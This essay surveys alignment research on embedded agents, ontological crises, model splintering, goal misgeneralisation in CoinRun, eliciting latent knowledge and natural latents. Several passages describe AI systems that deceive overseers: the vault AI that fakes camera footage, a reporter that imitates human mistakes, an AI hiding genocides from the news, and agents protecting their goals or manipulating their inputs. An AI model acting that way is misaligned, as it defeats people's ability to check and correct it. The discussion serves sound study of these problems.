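Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object to the boundary that most theories draw around the whole agent. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials.

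AIXI is like Alexei because its two machines can't read each other's memory, while every real robot or computer program is like Emmy. On the board with parameter tiles, the reward function was the only part of the design the agent could alter. To model an agent like Emmy, a designer would have to put the whole agent on the board, so that a badly aimed push could change what it believed or how far ahead it planned.

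Emmy is smaller than the world, which also affects her beliefs. Many guarantees about Bayes' rule assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate description of a world that includes her, so those guarantees don't apply to her.

Her decision procedure runs into trouble as well. The expected-utility formula asks what would follow from each possible action. But Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and a good enough world model could predict it. Suppose she is certain that she won't take some action $A$. If she works out the chance of a result $B$ given $A$ in the usual way, she gets

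$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\text{ and }A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. What she believes about her own decision procedure has stopped her from comparing her options.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead to a bad choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and spends a long time looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Their argument concerns the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

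1. Suppose there is a proof of the statement. The agent will find it, given enough time, and take the 5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true, since the agent takes 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is also true, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The agent can prove this about itself.
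5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can prove the statement.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars. More thinking time doesn't help, because the agent makes this error only when it has enough time to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the 10 dollars by default and the 5 dollars if it finds a proof. In a version that accepts any proof about the value of the two choices, the result depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

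Emmy's parts may also start to work against one another. If she wants to save the world and needs money, she might set up a subsystem whose only goal is to make money. That subsystem could then propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it. Emmy might also create such a subsystem by accident if she searches a large enough range of possible programs for one that works. An agent designed with one reward function could therefore end up with several.

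### When the designer writes the parts

The obvious reply is that a designer who writes an agent's parts doesn't have to infer them from its behaviour. If the program stores a probability of 0.5 for the left edge of the board, the designer can read it directly. Baccelli describes a similar position in decision theory, held by Robert Nau, who would treat probabilities as basic and rely on what people report about them instead of deriving them from choices.

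For a hand-written agent, this answers most of the argument from choices, but the designer still has to be careful when replacing a part. Suppose an engineer has the utilities from the second description of the diamond search, which work correctly with chances of 0.8 and 0.2. A new camera then provides a better forecast, with a 0.6 chance that the diamond is on the left. With these utilities, searching right first is now worth 6.75 and searching left first is worth 5.625, so the agent goes right. With the utilities from the first description, searching left first is worth 5.4 and searching right first is worth 3.6, so the agent goes left. The two agents made identical choices until the new forecast replaced their beliefs. Engineers can therefore test a utility function thoroughly with one world model and still get the wrong behaviour when they install a more accurate one.

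The reply is much weaker against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the designer didn't design the person whose wishes the agent is supposed to learn. People can tell the agent what they want, which is useful evidence, but the agent still needs some assumption about when to believe them. The reply also doesn't cover systems whose parts come from training, since a neural network has no separate component for beliefs unless its designers gave it one.

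The designer can avoid the five-and-ten problem by having the planner treat each action as a free input to the world model, regardless of what the agent would do. Most practical planners already work this way. But with this design the agent may misjudge situations in which other systems run the same program or can predict its choice, because its action is then connected to events that the planner treats as separate.

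Writing the parts separately also doesn't keep them separate once the agent is running. Whether that matters depends on what the agent can affect. A program that can only move pieces on a simulated board is much more like Alexei than Emmy. A more capable agent might protect its own goals, as Everitt and colleagues proved for agents that judge changes to themselves by their present utility function. Their proof applies to agents that plan optimally, however, and an agent too small to model its own world accurately could still damage its goals by mistake.

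## Does a reward keep its meaning when beliefs change?

When a new model listed the same two states in the opposite order and turned (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), anyone who noticed could have repaired the reward function by swapping the numbers back. A repair is harder when the new model contains nothing that matches what the reward was about. This is what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. (An ontology is the set of objects and states a model uses to describe the world.)

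In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmer writes the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but its utility function no longer assigns a number to anything it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem, in which objects we value turn out not to be part of a better model.

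### Translating the old goal

De Blanc's solution is to keep the old utility function and translate the new states into old ones. For each state $s$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives a probability distribution over the states $r$ of the old model. The new utility is then

$$U'(s)=\sum_r \phi(r\mid s)\,U(r)$$

He wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. If the models are nearly identical, the map should be nearly a one-to-one matching. He therefore looks for $\phi$ and a map back, $\psi$, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. For instance, to predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.

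He measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and large when $Q$ gives a low probability to something that $P$ makes likely. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the effects of action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ what the agent would see in each state. Written out to match his description, the quantity to minimise is

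$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi)$$

Each term adds up the divergences for all the starting states.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

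His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced this $\phi$. Each column shows how one new cell translates into old cells.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

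The new model's end cells match the old model's end cells, and its middle cell is split almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old model. The simulation can't be perfect, because four states can't represent five positions separately. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. When the same step is simulated through the old model, the prediction is a 50% chance of cell 5, a 36% chance of cell 4 and a 14% chance of cell 3. This error adds $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1, to the total divergence.

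De Blanc's agent has a utility of 1 in cell 4, at the right end of the old corridor, and 0 elsewhere. In the new corridor, its utility function becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so its goal is still to stand at the right end.

He doesn't discuss a goal in the interior, but the result follows from the same table. If the utility is 1 in old cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, it becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent would walk to new cell 4 and stay there, and it would value the middle cell about half as much.

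Whether that is right depends on why the designer chose the third cell. A designer who wanted the agent one step from the right-hand door would be satisfied with cell 4. A designer who wanted it two steps from the left-hand door would need it in the middle cell and would give cell 4 no utility. If the designer wanted it two-thirds of the way along, the ideal spot is now between those two cells, somewhat closer to cell 4. All three designers would have written the same utility function for the old corridor, so the method gives them the same translation.

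The value 0.496 comes from how well the middle cell can stand in for old cell 3 when the agent predicts its movements. It is not the chance that the designer wanted the middle cell, because the calculation doesn't take the designer's wishes into account.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it needs too much computing for large ones. It assumes that both models have the same sensors, actions and time steps. His search also found different maps from different starting points, so a designer might miss the best one. In practice, he would have the programmer write a utility function for one model that people can understand and, before switching the agent on, translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. The programmer would therefore need to know those models in advance.

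### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong approaches the problem through what he calls model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, argues that every concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of features that tend to occur together. The concept splinters when those features stop occurring together.

Their example is death. Doctors could once define it as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Heart surgery then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be walking about the next day. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients.

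*The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* applies the idea to a reward. A robot earns reward for using a laser to destroy blue cells, which are cancer cells that have been dyed. As the robot learns to recognise more features, it finds healthy cells that are blue, cancer cells that aren't, and dye floating freely in the body. It also gets little reward when it fires too much. Its past rewards fit the goal of destroying blue things, but also that of destroying cancer cells, if the reward was a slightly unreliable measure of that. The robot would now choose different targets depending on which goal it pursued.

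The same thing can happen in rocks and diamonds. Suppose every diamond so far has been clear and hard, and every rock dull and soft. The reward function could depend on either clarity or hardness. A new board contains clear, soft lumps of glass and dull, hard black diamonds.

| Object in the goal area | Score if clearness matters | Score if hardness matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diamond | +1 | +1 | +1 |
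| Ordinary rock | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Lump of glass | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Black diamond | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Armstrong has proposed a way to measure how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward function $r$ gets a weight $f(r)$, which is higher if it is simple and fits the past rewards well. Let $m(r)$ be the best score the agent could get if it pursued $r$ alone. The measure is

$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r)-m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

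This measure is what the agent loses by following one plan for all the candidates instead of the best plan for each. If the two candidates above each have a weight of one half, then on a board with a single ordinary diamond, the same plan is best for both and the measure is 1 − 1 = 0. If the board also has one lump of glass and one black diamond, the best plan for each candidate earns 2 per step under that candidate, but the best plan for the average earns only 1, so the measure rises to 1. By this measure, learning about a new feature does harm only if it gives the candidates different best plans.

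A concept can splinter because the agent's model changes or because the world does. The corridor always had five cells, and only the agent's beliefs about it changed. But a program that has learned to tell black cats from white dogs by their colour will fail on a white cat without having revised its model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts both kinds of splintering on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in fundamental physics. Most of the experiments are at the easy end. They move a trained agent to unfamiliar surroundings, but don't test what happens when an agent replaces its whole way of describing the world.

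### Keeping several goals in play

Franklin and colleagues define concept extrapolation as extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The surgical robot would do this by listing the goals that fit its past rewards, acting cautiously while it doesn't know which is right, and asking its programmers as soon as it can. It would repeat these steps as it learned more.

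Asking the programmers stops helping once the robot can predict or sway their answers better than they can. It would then have to rely partly on what less biased versions of them would say, and remain somewhat cautious permanently. Nobody has built such a robot. The essay's author later described it as more the "idea of a potential approach" than a well-crafted piece of theory.

Listing the candidates is hard. On AXRP, Armstrong gives the example of a program that learns to sort images of a 0 above a 0 from images of a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the images, so there are hundreds of possible rules. New, unlabelled images can narrow these down. If many show a 0 above a 1, the program needs to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If many combine the left half of one digit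 with the right half of another, it needs to treat the halves as separate features.

One cautious approach is to maximise the average in the table above. An agent that did this would bring in ordinary diamonds and gain nothing from touching glass or black diamonds. Averaging works less well when time spent on one candidate leaves less for another. Suppose nothing carries a penalty, a lump of glass takes one minute to bring in, a black diamond takes three, and the agent has twelve minutes. To maximise the average, it would bring in twelve lumps of glass, which are worthless if hardness was what mattered.

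Armstrong suggests giving each candidate diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of the scores. The agent would then divide its time equally and bring in six lumps of glass and two black diamonds. He calls this kind of mixing a placeholder for a full method, and admits it doesn't work for values that are direct opposites.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but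 it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent plays badly. The reward function was correct throughout and the agent had not tampered with anything, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level.

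Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels separated the two goals in those levels and made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun as its example of the problem.

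In CoinRun, a designer can at least say which goal is right. The right goal is less clear in another test by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training made that choice right or wrong.

### Trying out the remedies

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested concept extrapolation on CoinRun. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version, the "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two. In the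 full version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the right function. The agent then practised on the new levels with that function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time, so the first row serves as the baseline. Standard training gained 3.63 percentage points over that baseline, and full ACE gained 16.20. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

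Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that ACE can solve the CoinRun challenge, but their best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it isn't clear how many of those misses came from a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it in one game, where two candidates were enough.

Asking for help can also fail because the agent asks too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was unsure what to do. This raised its score, but the agent mostly asked after it had already made its mistake, when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. Asking when its view of the level looked unusual worked better, but neither method beat asking equally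 often at random moments.

To find out why, they trained two more programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. One received the raw image of the game, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the image. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably didn't include the coin. The coin had never given the agent any information that it couldn't already get from the right-hand wall, and the agent can't ask about a feature it hasn't learned to represent.

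A designer can also look for situations that separate the candidates and train on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss these situations. Suppose a mouse in a maze finds cheese in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so training that stops within 1% of the best score may never correct it. The paper instead proposes training the agent to minimise its regret (the shortfall from the best possible score) on the levels where that regret is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese then gets more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is small cannot misgeneralise badly on any level in the range considered.

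Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In the cheese maze, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The best method worked in all three of their games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it needed a program that could calculate the perfect score for each level. With a more realistic estimate of that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. These results all assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which for the glass and black diamonds would mean the designer had already decided how to score them.

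### What an agent does without a remedy

A trained agent can still prefer one goal over another when its training left both open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents were then trained again with another object. In the tests, each agent had to choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had shapes or colours the agent had never seen.

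The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Their predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, training on them in the opposite order could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

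Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, whereas the agent that went for the yellow gem had followed colour. The experiments differ in several ways, so their results don't conflict, but a designer can't assume that agents will always favour one kind of feature. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, though so far they have tested it only on small agents in mazes. If such predictions worked for larger systems, developers could predict how a goal was likely to extend to new situations.

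A designer who knows which extension is right may still be unable to train for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an AI system trained to answer questions, including some about things its trainers can't observe. The trainers want honest answers, but the system earns the same reward for answers they would judge to be true. The paper proves that no training method that depends only on feedback about the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would fail.

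### What each answer assumes

The proposals so far rely on different assumptions. The last column of the table applies each proposal to the agent whose goal was the third of four cells.

| Proposal | What has to be true | What happens in the five-cell corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the old goal | The structure of the two models shows which states correspond | The agent stands in cell 4 |
| Stay uncertain | The right goal is among the candidates, and they leave room for compromise | The agent may divide its time between cells 3 and 4 |
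| Ask | The agent notices the change in time, and people know the answer | The agent goes wherever the designer tells it |
| Define reward on inputs only | The inputs remain a reliable sign of what people want | It depends on how the designer wrote the rule |

De Blanc accepts that defining reward on inputs, as AIXI does, avoids an ontological crisis, but he finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate those inputs.

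Another difficulty in the corridor is that the agent's sensors give the same reading in every cell except the two ends. No single reading identifies old cell 3, so the designer would have to write a rule about the agent's history. In the old corridor, "reach the right end, then take one step left" and "reach the left end, then take two steps right" both lead to cell 3. In the new corridor, the first rule leads to cell 4 and the second to cell 3. Both rules still have a clear meaning, but by picking one, the designer has unknowingly chosen between the two cells.

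A designer can combine these proposals. ACE keeps two candidates and then asks a person, and de Blanc's map could supply candidates for a person to choose from. Of the four proposals, only asking adds new information about what people want, so it does best in the corridor example, where the designer knows the reason for the goal. It helps much less if the designer has never thought about the new situation.

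### Whether there is a right answer

Some critics would say that no fact determines how a goal should extend to conditions its designers never considered. One example is the goal of keeping a steady temperature. Armstrong points out to AXRP that the everyday idea of temperature has developed into at least two modern ones: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and how hot or cold a person feels. A designer who wanted to protect a laboratory sample would choose the first, and one who wanted people to be comfortable would choose the second. If the designer had no particular purpose in mind, there may be no correct choice for the agent to discover.

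Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, extends the objection. Suppose he has always wanted a large bank balance. His behaviour so far also fits wanting a large balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a small one after that. The record keeps growing, so the agent is always entering conditions it has not seen before. A cautious mixture doesn't help, because the two goals are exact opposites once the record reaches that length.

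Armstrong agrees that splintering in this sense happens constantly, but replies that an agent should ignore an extension that reverses a goal for no reason, just as scientists ignore the theory that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. If Filan wanted his balance to fall at that point, there should be some sign of it in what he says or does.

This reply works for the bank balance because everyone can see that the length of the record is irrelevant. Filan contrasts this case with a change that turned off everyone's consciousness, which would matter enormously. Armstrong accepts that people use their own judgement to tell these cases apart. An agent therefore needs some of that judgement before it can extend a goal sensibly. A preference for simple explanations can't supply all of it, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't separate what people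 want from how they make mistakes.

His other reply is that an agent doesn't need the one correct extension. He doesn't believe there is a "true essence of human value" to find, so he thinks theory can neither guarantee success nor rule it out. He argues that many different balances between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds, and that an agent would do well enough by finding any of them. He also points out that people have extended their values successfully before. The people who wrote "all men are created equal" did not mean to give women the vote, but later generations extended the principle to women's suffrage fairly directly.

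But the people who call that extension a success inherited it. Armstrong concedes that we use our values to judge whether a value has been extended well, and that this judgement has to be extended too.

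## Can a reward function find its target inside a learned world model?

De Blanc's designer knew what every cell of the old corridor meant and only had to carry that meaning over to the new one. A designer who trains a neural network to predict the rocks-and-diamonds board might get a belief state made of 64 unlabeled numbers. A reward function that scores beliefs has to turn those numbers into a count of the diamonds in the goal area, so someone has to find out which combination of them represents a diamond.

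### A goal that is easy to define and hard to locate

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because physics clearly defines what counts as diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. To set aside other difficulties, the entry assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, that its processor is separate from the world it acts on, and that it meets no other agents like itself.

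Even so, the designer has to connect the words "carbon atom" to something in the agent's model, which may contain no atoms, as in de Blanc's temperature example. The designer could require a model built from atoms, but would then have to reject a more accurate model that was built from something else.

### Values that depend on things nobody observes

Most things people care about are harder to define than diamond. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values depend mainly on latent variables, which are things a person infers but can't observe directly. People want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy, even though they may never find out whether the stranger is. But the stranger's happiness is a variable in their own model of the world, and that model may be wrong, as when someone who believes in ghosts wants them to be happy.

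Let $Z$ stand for the hidden variables in a person's model and $a$ for an action. The person prefers actions with a high value of

$$\mathbb E_{\text{person}}[u(Z)\mid a]$$

An AI system meant to help a person could use the person's model, but then it would share the person's mistakes about what each action will do. If it uses its own, more accurate model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to $Z$, which leaves the utility function $u$ without an input.

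Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low only if the pictures include mass graves, so the system may learn to keep genocides out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern person's. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve the problem either, because the system can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

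### The diamond in the vault

If the AI system's model is better than ours, perhaps we could ask the system questions. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this idea using an imaginary vault.

An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Its predictor takes a video of the room and a possible series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would like. Some of those actions would keep the diamond safe, but others would replace it with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

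Christiano and his colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. They want to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A designer could then base the reward on the reporter's answers instead of the video.

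People can label only the situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those labels. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

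| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera perfectly | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last situation, and people would label it wrongly because the tampering fools them too. If people also make mistakes in simpler situations, training favours the human simulator because it copies those mistakes. A reward based on the simulator's answers would again encourage the vault system to deceive people.

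### Two attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works whatever the predictor has learned. For each proposed method, they tried to describe a possible predictor that would lead the method to produce the wrong reporter. They rejected the method if they found such a predictor, however unlikely, so a rejection doesn't show that the method would fail in practice.

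One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator knows which one they used, but an observer might not think of it. A reporter that imitates the observer would then get some answers wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage.

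But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take much more computing than training the predictor did.

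The other proposal keeps the labels but penalises the human simulator for how it works. The simplest penalty is on complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model becomes more detailed or less like ours, while the simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as fields, the dictionary may have to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, and molecules into solid objects. Eventually the dictionary becomes longer than the simulator, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

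They also tried penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can finish the video, so a direct translator should be able to answer before the video is finished. Their counterexample is a thief who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore answer before the direct translator if it says "safe" as soon as the predictor can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

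The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator gives the same answer whether or not a hidden theft has taken place. A bad reporter can still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a situation that fits the video, then describing that situation.

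In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case. The impossibility theorem in the previous section covers only methods that rely on feedback about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out penalties that depend on a reporter's internal workings. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Center concentrates on the narrower task of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

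### When two learners must share a concept

The problem would be easier if people and AI systems tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth has some hope that they do, because a concept such as "tree" refers to a pattern in the world. Looking at one tree tells you about others, and a learner with a very different model could notice that too. Researchers use the term "natural abstractions" for concepts that many kinds of learner would form.

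*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one learner's model to another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation.* Once you know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells you anything more about the other: $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
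- *Redundancy.* Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$. Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can determine it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one portion is almost no help in predicting the motion in another portion some distance away.

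Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice's natural latent can be calculated from it. This holds because $X_1$ and $X_2$ both contain the value of $\Lambda$, and everything they have in common must pass through Bob's variable. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable can be calculated from each of them only if it satisfies redundancy.

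The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each observation leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about it.

On the dim board, one object in four is a diamond, which gives 0.81 bits of uncertainty about any object. Suppose two cameras each label the object correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One camera's label leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is 1.20 bits. This exceeds the initial 0.81 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If each camera instead labels the object nine times, with all mistakes independent, its labels leave about 0.07 bits and the bound drops to about 0.14. "This object is a diamond" is then close to a natural latent, and any model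 that fully explains the connection between the two sets of labels must nearly determine whether the object is a diamond.

This doesn't solve the vault problem. The theorem requires both learners to make the same predictions about the two observations, but the vault system is most dangerous where it predicts better than people do. A natural latent also captures whatever the observations have in common, which may not be what people care about. If a thief can send the same false picture to both cameras, the two feeds share the fact that a diamond *appears* on the pedestal. A designer would need another kind of observation, such as the weight on the pedestal, and a thief might fake that too. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Where one exists, people still have to work out which word refers to it, as Wentworth and Lorell point out.

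### A proof that failed and its replacement

A looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent replaces redundancy with the condition that once you have seen one observation, you learn nothing more about the hidden variable from the other. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), an essay by the same two researchers, gives the example of a room's temperature, which can fog a mirror and cause goose pimples. If both appear at about the same temperature, then once you know that the mirror is foggy, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your goose pimples. The temperature isn't a natural latent in the strict sense, because you still don't know exactly what it is, but "cold enough to fog the mirror" is nearly one.

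The looser kind is easier to look for in data, and the essay claimed to prove that wherever one exists, a strict one exists too, with a comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid, and the researchers couldn't repair it. A new proof from August 2026, written in a language that lets a computer check every step, shows that the strict variable's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the looser one's. The multiple was 1,771 in the first version, so a looser variable with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees only a strict one with an error of at most about 1.8 bits. Numerical tests suggest the true multiple is closer to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

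### Looking for a person in the model

An AI system that predicts people well must represent them in some way. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), by three participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, proposes to find one particular person in the model, called the operator, and have the system pursue that person's goals. The design has four steps:

1. Train a world model only to predict observations.
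2. Search it for anything that behaves like an agent, and pick out the operator. This gives a probability for each policy $\pi$ the operator might be following.
3. Infer the operator's utility function from that policy, expressed in terms of the model's own internal states.
4. Attach a planner that searches for actions with high utility.

The third step favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. In simplified form, the weight of a utility function $U$ is

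$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi'}\big(\mathbb E[U\mid\pi']\ge \mathbb E[U\mid\pi]\big)}$$

$K(U)$ is program length in bits, as in AIXI. The denominator is the chance that a randomly chosen policy $\pi'$ would do at least as well as the operator. The table applies the formula, with invented figures, to a user who usually pushes diamonds into the goal area but sometimes makes a mistake.

| What the user might want | Length in bits | Random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
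|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in, rocks out | 20 | 1 in $2^{30}$ | $2^{10}$ |
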